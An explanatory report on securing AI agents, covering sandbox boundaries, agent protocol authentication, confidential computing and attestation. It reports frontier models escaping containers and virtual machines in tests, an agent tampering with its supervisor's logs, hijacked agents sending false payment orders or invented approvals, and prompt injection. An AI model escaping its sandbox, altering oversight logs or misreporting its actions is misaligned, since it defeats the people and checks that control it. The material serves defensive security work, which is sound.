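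Allowlists block overreach on the network and make stolen data harder to send out. They don't help when data leaves through a permitted destination, as when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's documents to Anthropic's servers. The proxy is also software that the agent can attack. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* that the flaw in the July incident at OpenAI was in an internal package proxy, the test environment's only exit. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs. The network policy therefore depends on the boundary between the agent and the supervisor.

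### Wrong settings and broken boundaries

An agent can sometimes escape a container without exploiting a bug, because the kernel correctly enforces settings that allow too much access. Docker, the most widely used container software, has a *privileged* mode that removes most of a container's restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices. Developers sometimes turn it on because a program fails without it. They may also give a container write access to a sensitive host folder, or access to the interface that controls Docker.

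*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) says that such mistakes occur in developer tools and hastily built agents. It cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model read protected files because the host's Docker interface was misconfigured.

A stronger boundary doesn't correct a bad setting. If the firm's owner gives a virtual machine write access to her home folder, a hostile script inside it can change her files without attacking the hypervisor. The firm can find this kind of mistake by reading its own configuration. If the kernel, the Sentry or the virtual machine monitor has a flaw, the firm has to wait for a patch and may not know that it needs one. Reducing the amount of code that a script can reach helps only against these flaws.

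### What tests have found

Marchand and colleagues found that frontier models reliably escaped badly configured containers in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container tests released in March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at least once on every test. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August trial for the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October the startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent leak data despite the allowlist.

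SandboxEscapeBench doesn't show how often an agent could escape a patched, carefully configured container, because it put a known weakness in each test, told the model to escape and left out active monitoring. It also excluded escapes from virtual machines. The models ran in a simple harness without web search, so a better-equipped agent might do more. None of the original models passed a test in the two hardest of the five difficulty levels, but within two months Mythos Preview had passed every test in both.

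Dinaburg tested one developer's machine, and a general-purpose virtual machine monitor has many parts an agent can attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his warning that even running with a display gives an agent more to attack. But Dinaburg had updated QEMU and removed the features he didn't need before the third escape, so neglected updates don't explain the whole result. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in tests with the same model, but vulnerabilities remained.

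The best evidence on a minimal boundary comes from a $1 million challenge that Vercel set for its own sandbox. A researcher at the security firm pwn.ai read host memory from inside Vercel's live Firecracker microVMs and took control of a host in his own lab, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The flaw was in the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker, and pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration. So even a small, correctly configured monitor can fail because of a flaw in the kernel beneath it. Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month earlier, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, a Russian news report.

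The researcher directed the work and checked the results, while GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, so the challenge didn't test an agent acting alone. Vercel said that no report showed anyone reading customers' files. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* does describe AI agents escaping hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests. None of these findings shows how often agents would escape a fully patched microVM, so nobody can assume that the rate is close to zero. Amazon has taken a different approach by formally verifying its Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that separates virtual machines.

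### Threats that all four boundaries miss

A side channel can leak data across any of these boundaries, because code on both sides shares a processor. According to its documentation, gVisor relies on the host's kernel and the hardware to defend against such attacks. These boundaries also don't stop an attack from the host, because whoever runs the host can normally read a guest's memory. Confidential virtual machines are an exception, because the processor protects their memory from the host.

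Like the kernel's own checks, these boundaries do little about forgery and can't recognise misuse of granted access.

### Choosing a boundary for two agents

If the firm chooses all the invoice agent's tools and doesn't let the agent run scripts, an ordinary container is a reasonable choice for most of the work. The firm should leave privileged mode off, make the order records read-only and set a memory limit. It should allow traffic only to the mail server, the bank and the model provider, and have a proxy add the bank credential. These steps block most overreach, and a microVM would add little protection against the agent's main risk, paying a false invoice.

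Suppliers' attachments need a stronger boundary because a malicious PDF or spreadsheet can exploit the program that reads it. The firm could open each attachment in a sandbox, either gVisor or a microVM, that has no network access or credentials. The sandbox would return only the payee, amount and order number, and the firm would then delete the sandbox. Malicious code in an attachment would have to escape the sandbox to reach anything valuable. It could still return a false amount without escaping, so the agent would have to check the figures against the order records.

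An agent that downloads, builds and runs unknown software needs a virtual machine for the whole job. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges, according to Marchand and colleagues. Amazon took a similar approach when it first built Lambda, using containers to separate each customer's programs and virtual machines to separate customers. A virtual machine that boots in 125 milliseconds more than triples the total time for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds, but the delay is negligible for a build that takes several minutes.

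The owner of such an agent should give each job a new microVM without a display or shared home folder, keep credentials outside it and allow downloads only from a package proxy. The host's kernel needs prompt updates, as the Vercel finding shows. Firecracker won't work for jobs that require Windows or a graphics processor, so the owner has to use a larger virtual machine monitor or a separate physical machine for those. A separate machine is also safer for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because an escape would expose only a machine with nothing else on it.

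*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how a sandbox can fail when a program outside it reads files the agent has written. *Tracekit Box* addresses this by checking each changed file against a policy before it leaves the microVM. Without such a check, a developer who opens the finished project on her own computer may run the code that the microVM was supposed to contain.

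## What does authenticating messages stop?

Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, but a payment order has to leave the sandbox, and the program that receives it must check whether the agent sent it. Any program on the firm's network can put the invoice agent's name on a message. Authentication, the main defence against forgery, lets the receiver verify the name with a key that an impostor doesn't have.

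### One order and its tag

A *message authentication code* is a short string, or *tag*, that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to recompute the tag and checks that the two match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new message, even after collecting many genuine messages with their tags.

The most common kind, HMAC, uses a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short digest (32 bytes for the function SHA-256). Finding another input with the same digest is infeasible. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then

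HMAC(key, message) = H(key₂ ‖ H(key₁ ‖ message)),

where key₁ and key₂ are the key combined with two fixed constants. The second round of hashing matters. With SHA-256, an attacker who saw a single hash of the key and message could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid tag for the result.

With a *digital signature*, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A bank that shares an HMAC key with the firm could have computed the tag itself, so in a dispute the tag doesn't prove to anyone else that the firm sent the order. A signature does prove this, because the bank never holds the private key.

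Suppose the invoice agent and the payment tool share a key that no other program has, and each order carries

tag = HMAC(key, sender, counter, body).

The agent adds one to the counter for each order, and the tool stores the highest number it has accepted. Order 41 lists the invoice agent as the sender, and its body is "pay $1,200 to account 555".

| What an attacker does | What the payment tool finds |
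|---|---|
| Changes the account number on the way | The tag doesn't match the new body |
| Writes a new order in the agent's name | The tag is wrong, because the attacker lacks the key |
| Sends order 41 a second time | The tag matches, but the tool has already accepted number 41 |
| Sends order 41 again as number 42 | The tag doesn't match, because it covers the counter |
| Emails the agent an instruction to pay account X, which the agent follows | The tag matches, the counter is new and the sender is genuine |

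In the last case, the tool pays account X. The agent wrote the order and used its own key, so the message isn't a forgery. A digital signature would pass too. Stopping this payment requires checking the order's contents, for example against a list of approved payees.

The scheme also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the agent joins the fields without a separator, counter 4 followed by a body that starts with "1" gives the same bytes as counter 41 followed by the rest of that body. If the tool loses its counter when it restarts, it will accept an old order again. An attacker who controls the network can still block an order, and the tool will detect this only when a later order skips a number.

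### What the agent protocols check

Agents mostly use existing web authentication methods. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. In A2A, an agent reads another agent's *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, address and required credentials, before sending it tasks.

*TLS*, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts a connection and authenticates the data that passes over it. Usually only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. In *mutual TLS* the client presents one too, so the bank can confirm that the firm's machine is at the other end. TLS protects data only within a single connection. Many companies run gateways that decrypt traffic and forward it over a second connection. Such a gateway could change an order before forwarding it, and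 both connections would still pass TLS's checks.

An *access token* is a string that a login service issues to the agent, usually under the OAuth standard, and that the agent sends with each request. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so if the agent sent the same token to all its tools, a malicious currency converter could use it at the bank. A token *bound to one service* names the service it is for, so the bank can reject one that names the currency converter. But the bank still can't tell whether a token issued for it came from the agent or from a thief.

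A signature on an agent card protects the directions for reaching an agent. Someone who can alter a card can send calls to another machine or remove the login requirement, according to *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents. To check a card, the client puts the card's contents into a standard form and verifies the signature with a public key. The signature identifies this key and the web address that supplies it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A forger could therefore sign a false card with a new key and point to an address that supplies that key, so the client must decide in advance whose keys to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that even a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable.

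*HTTP message signatures*, which RFC 9421 standardised in 2024, cover chosen parts of a single web request, such as its address and a digest of its body. The signature travels with the request and proves that the holder of a particular key signed those parts, so a gateway can't change them unnoticed. To catch replays, the receiver also has to reject requests that are too old and remember which one-time numbers it has seen.

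The protocols leave much of this optional. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added an OAuth-based authorization framework in its March revision, but implementers could leave it out. Its June 2025 revision required clients to support tokens bound to one service, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens they could use elsewhere. The current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), dates from July and removes sessions, so each request stands alone. It recommends that clients identify themselves in every request, but a name without a credential doesn't prove who sent the request. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it issues a handle that the agent returns as an ordinary tool argument. Injected text could get a model to reveal the handle, so the server shouldn't treat it as proof of who is calling. The July version also tightens the authorization rules, according to the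 Model Context Protocol blog.

A2A version 1.0 added a standard way to verify signed agent cards and better support for declaring that an agent requires mutual TLS, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. Signatures and security requirements are both optional fields in a card, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. In AG2, developers must turn on signing and checking separately. A2A messages don't contain the caller's identity, so the receiver depends on the identity established by the connection or token.

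### What comparisons of the protocols found

Optional checks don't stop attacks when someone leaves them off. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, ran 50 trials of attacks on each of two other protocols, ACP and CORAL. ACP allows senders to sign each part of a message but doesn't require it. They wrote their own ACP server, which checked only some signatures because they believe many real servers do the same. Altered and replayed messages got through. CORAL's official server rejected every altered or replayed message, but in all 50 trials it let a client with an invalid key read a session's messages. In another test, it admitted an agent that wasn't part of the session.

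The same study rates A2A the weakest of the three, with 12 confirmed weaknesses, but bases that rating on earlier literature, not tests. It also describes agent cards as unsigned. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, by Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (February 2026), which compares MCP, A2A and two other protocols, describes them the same way. Version 1.0 allows signatures, but many deployments may not use them, and both criticisms still apply to those deployments.

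Anbiaee and colleagues also tested a problem that authentication alone doesn't solve. They connected an MCP client to two servers, one belonging to a legitimate payment company and one to an attacker. Both servers offered a payment tool with the same name. They asked the client 100 times to authorise a payment through the legitimate company.

| How the client chose between the tools | Payments sent to the attacker, out of 100 |
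|---|---|
| First in the list, legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First in the list, attacker listed first | 100 |
| Best description, attacker's sounds more trustworthy | 100 |
| Best description, attacker copied the legitimate one, ties broken at random | 52 |

The results show that a tool's name isn't enough to identify its provider. They don't measure how often real clients choose wrongly, since they follow from the rules the researchers gave the client. Mutual TLS wouldn't have stopped the payments, because the attacker's server could have proved its own identity. The firm can avoid the problem by specifying in the harness's settings which server provides the payment tool and which certificate it must present.

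### When an intermediary changes the message

A message between agents may pass through a broker or gateway run by another company. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) simulated an intermediary that rewrites such messages. On two programming benchmarks, the intermediary tried to insert a malicious function into the code that a chain of three agents was writing. With agents built in the AutoGen framework and no defence, it succeeded on every task. With another framework, CAMEL, it succeeded on 54% of tasks in one benchmark and 59% in the other.

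Signatures would expose the changes, but someone has to issue, store and replace the keys. MIRROR, which the researchers presented in October 2026, avoids keys by sending each message over several routes. With five routes it works as follows:

1. The sender fixes the exact bytes of the message and computes their SHA-256 digest.
2. Three routes carry the message and the digest. The other two carry only the digest.
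3. The receiver counts the digests and accepts one only if at least three of the five routes report it. A route that doesn't answer in time counts as reporting nothing.
4. The receiver takes the message from any route whose copy matches the accepted digest.

An intermediary can rewrite the message and compute a new digest, since that takes no key, but the new digest will differ from those on the other routes. If the attacker controls fewer than half the routes, the honest routes form a majority and the receiver accepts their digest. To get a different message accepted, the attacker would have to find one with the same digest, which means breaking SHA-256. At least one honest route also carries the full message, so the receiver can recover the original.

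In the tests, the attack never worked when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and always worked with three or more. As Lun and colleagues acknowledge, this result follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The method depends on routes failing independently, which the tests didn't examine because all five ran through one shared backend. If one provider carries three of the five routes, an attacker needs to compromise only that provider, so the researchers advise dividing five routes among three providers as two, two and one.

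In a test with a commercial model, having a language model judge each message multiplied token use by 35, while MIRROR added none. The judge also blocked up to 44% of legitimate outputs in some tests. But MIRROR sends extra copies of each message, and the researchers didn't measure the delay this causes.

Signatures are the better choice for the invoice agent because the firm and its bank can exchange keys when they set up the account. Lun and colleagues also prefer signatures wherever a system for managing keys exists. MIRROR may suit agents run by companies that have no such system. MIRROR can't help if the agent itself has been hijacked, since the agent would send the same bad order over all five routes.

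### When the sender's claim is false

Suppose the paying agent in Alhindi's accounts office receives a signed message that the director has approved an invoice. The signature identifies the sender, but the sender may have been hijacked or may have reported an approval that never happened. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes *Proof-Carrying Messages*, which add evidence from a source other than the sender.

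A separate service, the *signer*, holds the keys and keeps a log that agents can't write to. Each tool call goes first to the signer, which records the call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Important calls run in another program, which reports the result directly to the signer. When an agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message in that agent's name.

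The receiver can check the records without contacting the signer. The log is a *Merkle tree*: the signer hashes each record, repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. To show that a record belongs to a log of a million records, the agent supplies 20 other hashes. The receiver combines them with the record's own hash, and the result should match the signed hash. The receiver then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never marks a claim as proven if only the agent's own report supports it.

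The first version covers claims that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that a program reached a host, and that a program wrote a file. It also covers permission to act. For example, the director might allow one agent to pay a certain supplier up to $2,000 during the next hour. If the director also allows the agent to delegate, the agent can pass on a narrower permission, such as $500 for half an hour, but not a wider one.

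Connecting a claim to the right record was harder than signing the log. Agents name their own calls, so an agent could ask a person to approve a harmless file read under the name "refund-81-approved" and later cite that approval as permission for a refund. Ghosh's early tests also accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 request. The protocol now checks that the approval covers the action and terms in the message.

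Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them false, and compared it with models of other protocols.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signed A2A agent cards | 712 |
| HTTP message signatures, with replay checks | 682 |
| Signed payment mandates (the AP2 protocol) | 504 |
| Mandates, log receipts and HTTP message signatures together | 365 |
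| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The HTTP signatures caught 30 of 50 replays. They missed ten that arrived after the receiver restarted, because the receiver kept its list of used numbers only in memory. They missed nearly all the false claims because the sender had signed those itself.

The comparison favours Ghosh's system because Ghosh chose the types of false message and modelled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. Many of the messages also make claims about tests or files that payment mandates were never meant to check. The system's failures are more informative. All ten false messages it accepted cited genuine but outdated evidence, such as a test that had passed before someone changed the code. The system missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set beforehand: accepting no false messages, and proving at least 99% of honest claims with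 suitable evidence (it proved 97.4%). Checking a message took about a millisecond.

Proof-Carrying Messages would stop the paying agent from relying on an invented approval. They don't stop a hijacked agent from using a permission it really has. If the director approves a false invoice, the log will accurately show that approval.

### Stolen and shared keys

All of these mechanisms except MIRROR assume that only the right party can use a key or token. If the invoice agent keeps its key in memory, a hijacked agent can send the key to an attacker, who can then sign orders from anywhere until the firm replaces the key. Keeping the key in a signer outside the agent prevents this, much as a proxy protects the bank credential by adding it outside the sandbox. The attacker can still make the agent request signatures, but only while controlling the agent, and the signer can record or refuse each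 request.

Whoever runs the signer's machine can copy the key from memory, so moving the key doesn't protect it from them. Some processors can prevent the machine's operator from reading a key and can provide *attestation*, which is evidence of which code is using the key.

A central signer is also a more valuable target. In Ghosh's design, one key signs messages, permissions and the log. Anyone who stole it could pose as any agent, forge the director's approval and support it with false records. Independent witnesses can countersign the log, which would expose a rewritten history, but they don't countersign messages or permissions. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and permissions as work for the next version.

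Sharing a key causes problems even if nobody steals it. If the approving and paying agents in Alhindi's office used the same key, the paying agent could write its own approval and give it a valid tag. The firm's records wouldn't show which agent had written the approval, and replacing the key would interrupt both agents. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and key. On a single machine, the kernel can identify the sending program, so the agents don't need keys to authenticate their messages.

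Short expiry times reduce the damage from a stolen token. Louck et al. and Anbiaee et al. both criticise A2A for not enforcing them. An agent that pays invoices once a day could request a new token for each batch and let it expire within minutes.

### How secure is the cryptography?

An attacker who could break the cryptography wouldn't need to steal a key. HMAC depends only on its hash function, and known quantum attacks weaken a function such as SHA-256 only modestly. The most widely used signature methods, including RSA and the Ed25519 method that Ghosh uses, are more vulnerable because they depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

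In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, and encouraged organisations to begin switching. Both assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Nobody has proved this. NIST's draft report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) proposes to disallow RSA and Ed25519 signatures after 2035.

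The firm and its bank need to stop accepting payment orders signed with an old method before anyone can forge those signatures. Signed logs need protection for longer, because an auditor may rely on them years later. Ghosh's system can add a second signature to the log with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions rather than lattices, but its messages and permissions still use Ed25519 alone. Software updates can add new algorithms to TLS connections, but a firm that signs its own orders will also have to issue new keys to its agents and arrange for the bank to accept them.

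## What does hardware protection stop?

Some processors can protect a key, or a whole agent, from the machine's operator. Processors have also long helped the kernel confine programs. The invoice agent may need both confinement, to protect the firm's other data from it, and the newer features, to protect it from the hosting company.

### How hardware confines an agent

The page tables that keep programs apart depend on *privilege levels*, which reserve certain instructions, such as those that switch tables, for the kernel. A virtual machine adds a second set of tables, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai. The guest kernel's tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into a real location in memory. A hostile script that takes over the guest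 kernel can rewrite the guest's tables but not the hypervisor's, so it can't address another virtual machine's memory.

Page tables restrict only code that runs on the processor, but network cards, disks and GPUs can read and write memory directly. An *IOMMU* (input-output memory management unit) checks these accesses against separate tables for each device. Suppose the firm gives the agent's virtual machine direct control of a GPU, and hostile code in that machine tells the GPU to copy data out of the host kernel's memory. The copy fails if the host has used the IOMMU to limit the GPU to the virtual machine's own memory. If there were no IOMMU, the code could escape the virtual machine without exploiting a bug in the hypervisor.

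These features block overreach and escapes only if the kernel or hypervisor sets the tables correctly. They don't block host attacks, because the host controls the tables.

### How hardware protects an agent from its host

A *trusted execution environment* is a region of a processor whose contents the hardware protects from the machine's operating system and operator. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, but Intel plans to phase it out in favour of its newer TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *confidential virtual machine*, so the firm could move its agent into one without rewriting the agent's code.

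In SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when it returns. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page for another, so the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks that table on memory accesses. When a virtual machine pauses, the processor encrypts its registers too.

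Hardware protection doesn't restrict what the agent does to the outside world. If a poisoned email leads the agent to pay a fraudster, the processor protects the memory where the agent writes the payment order, but the order still goes out over the network. The hosting company is less likely to notice, since it can't inspect the agent's memory. It can still filter the agent's network traffic or turn off the virtual machine, because the hypervisor still supplies the network and processor time.

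*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, compares how much this protection helps against four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | What the hardware helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants instructions in text | Keeps data secret from the host while it stays inside | The model may follow the instructions and send the data out |
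| Another customer on the same machine | Blocks direct reads of memory | Side channels |
| Operator of the machine | Blocks reading and changing the agent's memory | Shutting the agent down or restoring old data |
| Hijacked agent that works with this one | Shows which code the other agent loaded | The other agent can still lie |

The operator could make the invoice agent pay invoices twice by restoring old data. Suppose the agent keeps its list of paid invoices on an encrypted disk, and the operator replaces the disk with yesterday's copy. The old copy decrypts correctly, so invoices paid today look unpaid. To prevent this, the agent would need a counter that the host can't reset, or the bank would have to reject duplicate payments. The operator can also see when the agent calls a tool and how much data it sends.

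### Releasing the bank credential to the right code

A dishonest hosting company could promise a firm a confidential virtual machine but run the firm's agent in an ordinary one. The firm can check for this with *remote attestation*, in which the machine's hardware provides signed evidence of which code the machine has loaded. A message signature, by contrast, shows only which key signed the message.

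Suppose the firm keeps the bank credential on a key server in its own office and wants to release it only to an approved version of the invoice agent. With SEV-SNP, the process could work like this:

1. **Measure the code.** As the host loads the virtual machine, the security processor updates a running hash for each page:

   new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions).

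The final digest of the loaded pages is the *measurement*, which changes if one byte changes or the same pages load in a different order. The key server sends the agent a random number. The agent then creates a new key pair and requests a report from the security processor that includes a hash of the random number and the new public key. The security processor adds the measurement, its firmware version and other settings, and signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip. The key server verifies the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with one the firm computed from its own copy of the code. It also recomputes the hash, checks the firmware version and confirms that debugging is off. After these checks pass, the key server encrypts the credential with the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key, which never left the virtual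 machine, can decrypt it.

If the measurement covers the harness and an employee of the hosting company adds a line that copies the credential, the measurement changes and the key server withholds the credential. In a typical setup, though, the measurement covers only the firmware, kernel, start-up files and initial processor state. It leaves out programs that the virtual machine loads from disk later, so the firm should put the harness in the start-up files or have those files check it. A correct measurement also doesn't show that the harness is free of bugs, and it doesn't change if an email hijacks the agent after start-up.

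The connection to the attested machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker could silently divert an attested TLS connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. So a valid report doesn't prove that the firm has reached its own server.

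### When the model runs on a GPU or elsewhere

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. A confidential virtual machine's encryption doesn't cover that memory, so the host could read the invoices there. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that prevents this. The virtual machine checks an attestation report from the GPU and sets up an encrypted connection to it, and the GPU rejects requests from outside that connection. The firm then has to check reports from both the CPU and the GPU.

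Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which confidential mode lowered a GPU's throughput by only 4–8%. Some designs reduce the slowdown further by protecting only part of the model, but the survey also describes a 2026 attack on one such design that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* covers weaknesses in the standard for encrypting the link between processor and GPU. These might let an attacker replay or reorder data, though AMD lists them as low severity.

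A confidential GPU still depends on the main (host) processor for its security. So does Google's first confidential TPU (Google's own AI chip), which uses AMD host processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

Many agents instead call a model over the internet. The confidential virtual machine then hides the invoices from the hosting company but sends them to the model provider, which can read them. Attestation can show that the harness contacts a particular provider, but not which model the provider ran or what it did with the text, even though the model's answer determines whom the agent pays. The firm can trust the provider, ask it to attest its own servers, or run an open-weight model on a confidential GPU.

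### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that tries to make this protection practical for large numbers of agents by running many of them in one confidential virtual machine. A separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD host supports only about 500 such machines.

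Omega uses hardware encryption to protect the whole virtual machine from the host, and three hardware privilege levels to confine the agents inside it. A small monitor has the most privilege. The software that schedules agents and checks their tool calls against a policy has the next level. The agents and the model have the least, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite the checks. The user verifies the virtual machine and GPU once. After each task, Omega returns a shorter report that covers the agent, model, policy, input and result.

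| Omega compared with | Time per turn | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | 36% longer | 3.3 times slower |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer | 65 times faster |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 5–20% shorter | 181 times faster |

The prototype didn't include the privilege levels, and the researchers ran these tests without measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Nobody has yet tested whether the levels would contain a hijacked agent. The first attestation is slow, at 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 seconds for the model, though Omega can reuse most of the result.

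The researchers also tested the policies against injected instructions. Without a policy, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of attack. With a policy, none succeeded, although the policy for altered money transfers worked by asking the user to confirm. The team wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would handle unexpected attacks. Blocking an attack also didn't always get the task done. The best model chose the correct tool call for 99% of requests normally, 71% under attack without a policy, and 81% under attack with one.

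These policy checks are software and would work in an ordinary virtual machine too. The confidential hardware adds assurance that the host hasn't changed them. Bodea and colleagues leave side channels and physical attacks out of scope.

### Proving that a check ran

The firm might instead rent an invoice agent from another company, which says it screens every response. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to verify such a claim. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a trusted execution environment, which measures it. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper.

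For a request x and a response r, the hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code, recomputes the hash, and checks that both match the report, while the agent stays secret.

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw this way on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They altered the guardrail, the report or the response in 210 trials, and verification correctly failed in all of them. The guardrails and responses took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because the protected region needed more memory.

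The researchers warn against treating the proof as proof of safety:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, caught only 54% of unsafe examples.
- A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find ways past it.
- A flaw in the wrapper could let the unmeasured agent run commands and skip the guardrail. They suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not programs.
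- Users have to decide for themselves whether to trust any remote services the wrapper calls.

The last warning applies to the paper's own test, which reached Llama Guard through a remote service. The report could show that the wrapper called the service, but not that the service ran Llama Guard. This version also doesn't protect users from a dishonest Amazon, because Amazon's hypervisor makes the measurement.

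### Keeping the approval key on a separate device

The firm can also move the payment key off the server and into a *hardware security module*. This device stores keys and signs data internally, so even the server's operator can't copy the keys. But a hijacked agent can still ask the module to sign fraudulent orders, as it could with any separate signer.

A device with its own screen and button gives better protection. The firm could have its bank require a signature from the owner's device for any payment over $5,000 or to a new account. The device displays the account and amount from the order it will sign, and signs only after she presses the button. A hijacked agent can show her a false figure on her computer but can't change the device's screen. A security key that only requires a touch lacks this protection because the owner can't see what she is signing.

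She can still approve a false invoice that looks genuine. The firm should reserve the device for unusual payments, because Claude Code's users readily approved requests when there were many.

Many PCs have a *trusted platform module*, or TPM, which stores keys apart from the operating system but has no screen. TPMs can also have bugs. In August 2026, TechSpot reported on two flaws in AMD's TPM that a local attacker with elevated rights could use to read sensitive data.

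### Removing memory errors with CHERI

Many hijackings and escapes begin with a memory error. Suppose a PDF reader sets aside 1,000 bytes for a font's name, and a malicious invoice supplies 1,200. If the program doesn't check the length, an ordinary processor lets it write the extra 200 bytes over whatever is next in memory, and the attacker may be able to use those bytes to take control of the program. Page tables don't prevent this, because the overwritten memory belongs to the same program.

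CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, blocks the write. It replaces each *pointer* (a stored memory address) with a hardware capability, which contains the address, the limits of the region it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. A hidden tag marks the capability as genuine. If a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working. In the example, the capability covers 1,000 bytes, so the processor stops the PDF reader when it tries to write byte 1,001, and the attacker gains nothing beyond shutting down that program.

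CHERI stops a program from reaching outside a region of memory or using a forged pointer. Stopping a program from using memory after freeing it requires extra software to cancel old capabilities. CHERI doesn't correct mistakes in a program's logic, such as a missing check on who may approve a payment, and it has no effect on prompt injection.

Developers have to recompile their software for CHERI and sometimes change it. Arm has built a research processor, Morello, that supports CHERI, but Intel's and AMD's server processors don't. For now, the firm can get some of the same benefit from tools written in Rust.

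### Side channels and induced faults

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not every trace of how a program uses it. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious operator could reconstruct users' prompts to a language model in an Intel TDX virtual machine without decrypting any memory. If the invoice agent ran its model there, the prompts would include suppliers' emails. The leak occurs while the main processor converts text into the numbers a model works with, so a confidential GPU doesn't prevent it. All three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable.

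Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to the same research, classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its own technology. The researchers built a text converter that uses memory in the same way whatever the text is, and they report an acceptable slowdown, but this fixes only one leak in that component.

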